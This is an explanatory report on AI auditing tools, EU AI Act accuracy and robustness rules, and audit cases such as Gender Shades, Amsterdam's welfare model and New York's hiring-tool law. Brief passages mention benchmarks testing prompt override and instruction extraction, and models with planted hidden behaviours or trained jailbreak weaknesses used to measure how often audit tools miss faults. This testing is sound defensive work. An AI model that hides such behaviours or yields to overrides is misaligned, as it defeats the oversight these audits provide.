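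AI Verify, a toolkit that Singapore's government launched in 2022, combines technical tests with questions about a company's processes. The tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness in conventional models, such as classifiers. The toolkit produces a report, but it doesn't set an ethical standard or guarantee that a system is free of bias. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, does similar work for language models, using benchmarks and red-teaming. Users choose "recipes", which each pair a dataset with a way of scoring the model's answers, and can report the results alongside their own answers to process questions. Companies can run both toolkits on their own systems, so an auditor would want to repeat the tests.

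COMPL-AI is tied more closely to the law. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI built it in 2024 by translating the AI Act's principles into technical requirements and choosing benchmarks for each. It gives language models scores from 0 to 1, but these reflect the researchers' interpretation of the Act, and no authority has to accept them.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. To certify an organisation, an outside body checks that it has policies, clear responsibilities and procedures for assessing risks and correcting problems. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers. Good management makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault, but a certified company could still sell an exam-monitoring system that accuses too many innocent students.

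Papademas and colleagues found that the 24 trust marks, or quality labels, in the OECD's catalogue mostly cover the late stages of a system's life, when a team validates the finished system or monitors it in use. Far fewer cover planning or data collection. The late stages are the right ones to test if an auditor wants to know how the finished system behaves. But if the developer of an exam-monitoring system collected too few recordings of disabled students, fixing that later may be expensive. The marks are also aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and much less often at regulators. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use the marks mostly to regulate themselves.

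### From Article 15 to a benchmark

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. If it continues to learn in use, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The system must resist attacks, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't set a minimum score for any of these requirements.

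COMPL-AI assigns several benchmarks to robustness. One takes multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and adds typing errors or other changes that shouldn't affect the answer. Others make small edits that should change the answer, such as turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one. COMPL-AI also checks whether a model contradicts itself. Its security benchmarks test whether a user can override the model's instructions or get it to reveal them.

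Suppose a recruitment tool uses a language model with high scores on all these tests. The scores show that typing errors rarely change the model's answers to general knowledge questions, but not whether a typing error in a CV changes an applicant's ranking, or how often the tool picks suitable applicants. The benchmarks also don't cover poisoned training data, the software around the model or the effect of a year of updates.

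Much of this gap is unavoidable, because COMPL-AI tests general models and Article 15 applies to finished high-risk systems. A low score would still be a useful warning to a company choosing a model to build on, but a high score is less informative, especially now that the strongest models correctly answer most questions like those in MMLU.

An auditor could test the recruitment tool more directly by making harmless changes to real CVs, such as a different layout, and counting how many decisions change. If 2% changed, someone would still have to decide whether the tool had an "appropriate" level of robustness.

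### When the rules apply and which standards exist

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

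Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale indefinitely without meeting Article 15, as long as its design didn't change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

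The amendment also makes bias testing easier. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias when strictly necessary. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that develop or use other AI systems. The recital explaining the change doesn't mention independent auditors.

Harmonised standards are meant to give companies a clearer way to show that they comply. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, which has asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it is then up to the authorities to prove otherwise.

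EN 18286, which sets out how a provider should manage quality, was the first of these standards to appear (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It supports a presumption that the provider's quality management meets the Act's requirements, but not that any particular product is accurate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create that presumption. The European Commission requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management that the Act requires.

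The standards for Article 15 are still drafts. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, dated January 2027, in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN began a separate project on accuracy on 4 August 2026. The accuracy standard won't be specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set a limit on how many innocent students an exam monitor may flag. The cybersecurity standard reached public enquiry in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

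In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish the work by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts. The measures also allow a standard to skip the final formal vote. Faster drafting could leave outsiders less time to object to a weak requirement. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness about how the standards are made.

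### What surveys of the tools found

Most of these tools are designed for companies to assess themselves. Jacqui Ayling and Adriane Chapman searched for AI ethics documents up to the end of 2020 and found 169, of which 39 contained concrete tools. Nearly all were for internal self-assessment, and companies generally didn't have to publish the results, according to a summary by Dotan (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*. Citizens and the people a system affects seldom took part. The survey is old, and the later count by Ojewale and colleagues includes many tools for outside auditors. But a completed self-assessment gives outsiders little to check unless the company also publishes its evidence.

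Wong, Madaio and Merrill studied 27 toolkits and found that they mostly presented ethics as technical work for individual developers, though they often called for a wide range of people to take part. The toolkits gave little guidance on conflicts of power within an organisation. For example, an engineer who finds that an exam-monitoring system flags too many disabled students can report the result, but may need a manager's approval to delay the launch, and a fairness library doesn't help the engineer get it.

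Some tools recommend unsuitable methods. Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum reviewed 18 AI governance tools in *Risky Analysis* (2023) and found that more than 38% mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three methods they considered faulty. These were LIME, SHAP, and the four-fifths rule when used outside US employment, for which regulators designed it. The figure doesn't separate tools that only mention a method from those that run it. But the concern is sound, because SHAP poorly predicted the effect of changing a feature in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. AI Verify uses SHAP for its explainability test, so a company could follow the instructions and still draw a false conclusion about why its model made a decision.

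Most developers of such tools don't report checking whether they work. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* and found evidence of such checks for only 36.3%. They counted even a hypothetical case study as evidence, so the share with proven benefits is probably much smaller. The review may have missed tests that other people did later. They warn that untested tools can create a false sense of assurance.

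Ayling and Chapman found more tools for the early stages of development, while Kuehnert and colleagues found few that help an organisation decide whether to build a system at all. These findings seem to conflict partly because Ayling and Chapman sorted tools by when people use them, and Kuehnert and colleagues sorted them by the stage they deal with. For example, people may read a model card after a system's release, but it describes how the team built the model.

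### The case for shared templates

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics as a service* that most of these tools are either so flexible that a company can choose the most convenient interpretation, or so strict that they ignore the circumstances. Developers may also complete them once to get a label and then forget about them. Morley and colleagues still consider the tools a valuable foundation, and point out that medicine has turned abstract ethical principles into working protections. They recommend evaluating a system repeatedly, including after release.

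Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice*, describe a free web application for small companies, which may have no lawyer who specialises in AI and no idea where to start. Academics and an Italian AI firm developed it together after finding that compliance experts often write checklists in language other staff can't interpret, and that people then skip important decisions. The application is mainly for product managers, who can assign each task to a suitable colleague and export the answers as a document for outsiders to read. It also covers matters that the AI Act leaves vague or voluntary, such as a way for people harmed by a system to complain. Hollanek and colleagues mainly describe how they built the application, so it isn't yet clear whether using it improves anyone's system.

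Shared templates also make claims easier to compare. Suppose one supplier of exam monitors advertises 98% accuracy and another 85%. The first supplier's system could have caught nobody if very few people in its test data cheated. The university could discover this if both suppliers had to state how many people in their test data cheated, how many of those the system caught and how many honest students it flagged.

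## What happened when audits with these tools were run on real systems?

Auditors have published many findings about real systems, but few cases are documented from the first test to what the system's owner did next. Three of the best documented concern face-analysis software, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam and hiring tools in New York City. In all three, auditors mainly compared outcomes between groups.

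### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial face analysis services without access to their inner workings. The services, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++, classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each photograph by sex and skin type, sent the photographs to the three services and counted the errors.

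Microsoft's service misclassified 6.3% of the faces overall, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. No company's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above 0.8%. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies.

| Service | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
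|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first study had released new versions by then. Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those the other companies had in 2017, which suggests that being named in public had more effect than general progress in the technology. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. Reusing the photographs made the results from the two years comparable, but the second test didn't measure how much the services improved on other faces.

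These versions are long out of date. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its service, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's sex. Protests over policing also put pressure on the companies in 2020, so these changes can't be credited to the audits alone.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its own model before using it, which many authorities don't do. Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* followed the Amsterdam project and published their investigation in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the investigation's methods and results.

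The model, Smart Check, scored each welfare application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It didn't use sex, nationality or age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow feature by feature.

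The original model looked unfair to a different group depending on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

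The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants did 29% worse on that measure. The measure in the third row matters more for people who had done nothing wrong, and the non-Dutch rate on it was 70% higher. Dutch applicants did worse on the last measure.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality, and it did the reverse among the rest. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

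The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes the model as fairer than caseworkers on almost all sensitive characteristics and better at choosing which applications to investigate. The page, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still contains both claims and doesn't mention what happened in the pilot.

In the pilot, in spring and summer 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The direction of the bias reversed.

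| Who chose the applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, on test applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, on test applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

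The training data is part of the explanation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags. It wouldn't obviously have corrected the bias, and nobody has established why the bias reversed.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% interval for the gap of 3.3 percentage points would run from about −0.3 to 7, so the pilot couldn't have shown whether the model treated women worse.

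The city faced the same difficulty. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that project manager Paul de Koning said the city couldn't "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. He and others wanted about another year to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

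The process was still biased after the city stopped the model, because the work went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

Some objections to Smart Check were about whether the city should score applicants at all, rather than about error rates, and no fairness metric could have settled them. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had already dropped some variables, including age, on the council's advice.

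European data protection law prevented the city from giving the reporters individual records, so to study the pilot they sent the city their tests, which officials ran on the real data. The city returned totals for eight demographic comparisons. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first, as far as its reporters know. The reporters had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain.

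### What New York City requires

Amsterdam tested its model by choice. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who rely heavily on certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses such a tool.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection-rate ratio, which the law calls the impact ratio. If it scores people, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. No ratio counts as a fail, even one below four-fifths.

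Ratios based on the median score can be misleading when an employer uses a different cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 510 men and 490 women are above the median. The published ratio for women is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 75 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers in late 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might. After checks and follow-up emails, the total was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report.

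These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, which depends partly on how much weight managers give the tool's output, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no tool that needs an audit, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

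The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 ratios (about 2%) below 0.8. The study also gives 96% as the share above the threshold, which doesn't match this count. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to do this because the largest fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a poor result could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

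*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024, which took hundreds of hours to find. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. This can be consistent with the 2% in the earlier study, because an audit often reports dozens of ratios and is counted in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

Many of the results were also uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If those 50 were all women the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published audits and found that 70% of the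 ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits contained almost no information about the employer's own hiring. The law allows employers to pool data with others who use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit with few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires.

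### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their company, DCI, carries out audits under the law, so it would benefit from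 stricter enforcement.

The department relied on complaints, though most applicants cannot know that a tool rejected them or that the tool needed an audit. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of published audits and checks that employers renew them each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had found. In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers to prepare for tougher enforcement, but the main weakness remains because of these refusals. An employer that publishes nothing is still unlikely to attract attention.

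### What auditors say about their tools

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from technology companies, universities, newsrooms, government and non-profit organisations, mostly in North America. Many couldn't find one tool that covered what they needed. A government auditor described searching for open-source tools and combining them, which takes the expertise to know what to look for. Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners, which found that 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

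Getting usable data took more effort than calculating metrics. Journalists and other outsiders often wrote their own programs to collect data from websites, and these broke whenever a site changed. Even a government auditor with access to internal data said 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. The survey of 390 tools found none designed for this task.

Practitioners disagreed about asking companies for access. One wanted a way to force companies to hand over data, and complained that the people companies let in are usually "willing to say nice things". A journalist thought inside access could be a trap, and preferred to study outputs because they affect people. Companies that offer a research interface often ask auditors to explain their plans first, which gives the companies a chance to prepare.

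Collecting data independently has its own risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. Auditors also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and one journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane". Practitioners wanted to publish data and code so that others could repeat their analysis, but this can be hard when the audited product changes every few weeks.

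### Audits inside organisations

Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, tried to make this work more systematic. They adapted a procedure for auditing ordinary information systems and piloted it on real uses of machine learning in two organisations. Both belonged to the consortium developing the procedure, so the pilots tested whether it was practical when participants were willing.

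The auditor and the organisation first map the system onto four stages: defining the task, managing the data, managing the model, and deployment. For each stage, they use questions from a European Commission checklist to identify the main risks, and agree on the evidence to collect. The auditor then gathers what the developers disclose, such as documentation, which the auditor has to take on trust. The auditor also runs experiments, which require access but can show whether the documentation is right.

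The procedure also separates compliance tests from custom tests. A compliance test checks whether the system meets its developers' own specification. This can't reveal a problem that the specification overlooks, so auditors may design custom tests, though the results are harder to compare with other audits. In Amsterdam, for example, the reporters' custom tests revealed the worse results for parents. The city says its own bias analysis didn't consider whether applicants had children.

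### Which failures better tools could fix

Better measurement would have helped in some of these cases. New York could replace the median with the cut-off that employers use, and Amsterdam could have worked out beforehand how many applications its pilot needed. But Amsterdam's measurements were good enough to show that the model wasn't working, because the city kept testing after launch, and an official was prepared to act on the results.

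Auditors also had trouble getting access to data and models. An auditor in New York can't calculate a reliable impact ratio if the employer never recorded applicants' race, however good the software. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this problem by building their own test set and running it on services that anyone could buy. Outsiders can't run their own tests on a welfare model used only inside a city office, or on the deactivated model in the Hugging Face investigation.

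New York's most serious failures were in scope and enforcement. Even a perfect fairness toolkit wouldn't reveal a hiring tool that its owner had decided not to audit, or make the city act on a bad result.

These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. All of them became public because researchers published their results, officials cooperated or a law required disclosure. A company that audits a system privately may leave no public record, whether it then repairs the system, abandons it or ignores the result. Only the face-analysis audits have figures from before and after publication along with companies for comparison, and the evidence that publicity caused the improvement comes from just five companies. For New York, *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination in hiring.

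## How should audit tools be built and checked from here?

When an audit tool finds nothing wrong, either the system is sound or the tool has missed a fault. Judging which is more likely requires the tool's miss rate (the share of faulty systems it passes) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound systems it flags). Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems have a fault, and a tool flags 10% of the sound ones. If it misses 20% of the faulty systems, 10 of the 865 that pass are faulty, or about 1.2%. If it misses 80%, 40 of the 895 that pass are faulty, or about 4.5%. A pass is then very weak evidence that a system is sound, since 5% of all the systems were faulty to begin with.

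Kim and colleagues make evidence of usability and effectiveness one of their five requirements for an assurance process, because most existing tools lack it.

### Testing tools on planted faults

Researchers can measure both rates by running a tool on systems whose faults they already know. The table outlines a study for one tool in each area.

| Tool | Faulty systems | Sound systems | A miss |
|---|---|---|---|
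| Investigator agent (interpretability) | Language models with a planted hidden behaviour | Copies with the same amount of harmless extra training | The agent reports nothing, or the wrong behaviour |
| Fairlearn's selection-rate ratio (fairness) | Simulated hiring tools with a true ratio of 0.7 | Simulated tools with a true ratio of 0.9 | A measured ratio of 0.8 or more |
| garak (security) | Models trained to give in to one kind of jailbreak | The same models without that training | The scanner doesn't report the weakness |
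| One-run privacy audit (privacy) | Training programs that add too little noise | Correct programs with a known ε | The measured lower bound doesn't exceed the claimed ε |

AuditBench already supplies the faulty language models, but it has none without faults. The fault-free models also need some extra training, because any narrow training leaves traces that an auditing agent could mistake for a fault. The agent must also be allowed to answer that it found nothing.

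For the fairness tool, suppose the faulty systems select 50% of men and 35% of women, and the sound ones select 50% and 45%. With 100 applicants of each sex, the measured ratio of women's to men's selection rates would misclassify more than a fifth of the systems of each kind. With 1,000 of each sex, it would misclassify less than 1%. The study should then repeat the test with some applicants' sex missing or wrongly recorded, as happens in real audits.

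A scanner can miss a weakness because its prompts never trigger it or because its detector doesn't recognise the harmful answer. If the prompts work on 70% of the faulty models and the detector catches 80% of those cases, the scanner finds 56% of the faulty models. People would have to label a sample of answers to tell the two errors apart.

For the privacy audit, the planted error could be the one that Tramèr and colleagues found in published code. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than 5% of the time, the tester would need to run the audit on 59 correct programs with no false alarms.

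The amount of computing required varies widely. The fairness study is a simulation that an ordinary computer can run. The privacy study would require training many small models, and AuditBench needed specially trained language models and thousands of runs of an AI agent.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, such as those in CHIVE, so a tool's real miss rate could be much higher than the published one. Anyone who publishes a miss rate should say which kinds of fault it covers. Testers should also keep some of the faulty systems secret so that developers can't tune their tools to find those faults.

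### Auditing the connections between parts

A hospital might use one AI model to summarise patient records and another to estimate each patient's risk from the summaries. Both models can pass their own tests even if the summaries leave out something the second model needs. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) call a check of such connections a system integration audit. Aircraft makers have used these audits since the 1960s, with outside auditors, a set standard and tests of the assembled system.

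Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits of this kind. They distinguish connections between the parts of one system, between a system and the place where people use it, and between several AI systems. The hospital's two models are an example of the third type, and an audit of how doctors act on the risk estimates would examine the second.

About two thirds of the documents proposed or outlined an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Few measured anything specific to integration. Six looked at compatibility (such as whether software versions match), five at completeness, and four at oversight (who has the authority to overrule the system). Some auditors claimed to have tested a whole system but reported only the accuracy of its model. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard, and nearly three quarters described internal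 audits. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

The review's searches ran in November 2024, so it misses most recent work on AI agents, but the main obstacle it identifies remains. A hospital that buys its summariser from an AI company can't inspect the model, and the AI company can't see the hospital's patients or procedures. Only a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside suppliers. A full integration audit would need several companies to open their records, which makes it slower and more expensive than testing one model.

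### Monitoring a system after release

Systems also change after an audit. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating an audit as continuous monitoring. The auditor turns a requirement into a measurable limit, keeps estimating the risk that the system has broken it, and intervenes when that risk becomes too high. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

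Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work well for this. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Some of the statistical methods that Vadlamani and colleagues cite avoid this by keeping a running score. Suppose an exam monitor may wrongly flag at most 5% of honest students, and the auditor wants to know if the rate has doubled to 10%. The score starts at 1. For each honest student the auditor checks, it is multiplied by

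$$\frac{0.10}{0.05} = 2 \;\text{ if the system flagged the student, and by }\; \frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 0.947 \;\text{ if it did not}$$

If the true rate is 5%, these multipliers average exactly 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. If the rate is 10% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after about 150 students. A long good record pushes the score close to zero, which makes it slow to react to a later fault. The auditor can restart the score for each new version, but every restart adds another chance, of up to 5%, of a false alarm.

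Someone still has to establish which students were honest, and in many systems people learn the right answer late or never. Vadlamani and colleagues also point out that few agreed definitions of safety are precise enough to monitor. Fairness is easier to specify, but the COMPAS dispute showed that two sides can monitor the same system against different limits and reach opposite verdicts.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose combining automatic monitoring with periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They also propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. For example, a fairness result for one version of a hiring tool would lapse when the supplier replaced the model.

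### Finding harms and involving the people affected

Monitoring can only detect problems that someone has thought to measure. Ojewale and colleagues therefore recommend more tools for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for consequences. They also want affected people to play a larger part in audits. Their survey found no public registry of audit reports, and creating one would be a practical first step.

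Some methods for involving the public already exist. In about 40% of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, users helped audit the system and sometimes led the audit. Users can report faults that developers wouldn't think to test for. But people who choose to report problems aren't a random sample, so their reports can show that a harm exists but not how common it is.

Taking part in an audit can also be difficult. Kim and colleagues assessed a housing system, and an employee who used it said the interview questions were far from their usual way of thinking. The employee doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. An auditor could instead ask applicants what happened to them and leave it to specialists to connect the answers to the model. A software tool doesn't replace the staff time this takes.

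### A prototype for a whole assessment

Kim and colleagues designed a procedure that covers a system from the decision to use AI through monitoring after release. They call it assurance instead of auditing because it examines how the team worked as well as what the system does, and because it's meant to help the team improve.

The assessor first identifies the people who lead, design, develop, deploy and use the system, and those it affects. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage, and a script provides questions for each role. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then grades the process and the outcome at every stage on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The overall grade reflects how the system compares with good practice. A separate grade for inadequate access prevents a company from getting a good report by withholding its records.

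The researchers tried the procedure on two systems, interviewing 11 people for one to two hours each. One system, which tagged business documents at a large private firm, was no longer in use. The other, which helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, was still in testing. An accuracy test of the private firm's finished model wouldn't have revealed that leaders had pushed for the tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The researchers learned this from the interviews, in which a designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for".

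These pilots are weak evidence that the procedure works. The first helped shape the grading scale, so it wasn't an independent test. The researchers carried out both assessments themselves. They also collected no data on either model's performance, so the grading of outcomes is largely untested. Most of the six experts who reviewed the procedure judged it sound, but they did so after a ten-minute presentation and without using it. Nobody knew in advance which faults the two systems had, so the study can't show how many the procedure missed.

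PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, partly funded the work. Kim and colleagues still report an obstacle to selling this service. An expert from a large car company couldn't imagine any organisation the expert had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Companies may be more willing if the assessment comes early, when they can abandon a bad idea before spending much on it.

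### Stating how certain a conclusion is

An auditor who has only read a company's summary and one who has examined its models and interviewed its staff can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to each conclusion about the developers of the most capable models. The level describes how much the auditor had to take on trust.

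| Level | Evidence behind the conclusion | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, and mainly about one system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for developers of the most capable models |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
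| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and coverage of all relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence could include model internals, training records, computing usage, minutes of safety decisions and staff interviews. For the upper levels, auditors would also need ways to check that a company hasn't hidden a model or altered a record. Cryptographic proofs could help, but they are still too slow to cover everything a large developer does.

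A high level doesn't mean that a system is safe, since an AAL-2 audit could still find serious faults. Buyers may read the level as a safety rating anyway, much as they might misread a management certificate. A report can reduce this risk by giving the finding and the level in the same sentence, for example "we found no serious weakness in information security, at AAL-1".

Brundage and colleagues include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI systems and would gain work from the proposal. They want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent checks of the audits themselves, with public results.

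### Vetting and paying the auditors

Many assessors are small organisations that may depend financially on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. A company that picks its own auditor can also try several and publish only a favourable report. If each auditor independently has a 20% chance of passing a faulty system, a company that hires up to five in turn has a 67% chance of getting a favourable report.

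The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. AI companies that opted in would fund the system through fees. They could no longer choose their own auditors, and auditors would have less reason to please a company in the hope of another contract. But the companies with the most to hide could decline to join. The paper also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure, which a federal clearinghouse could face too.

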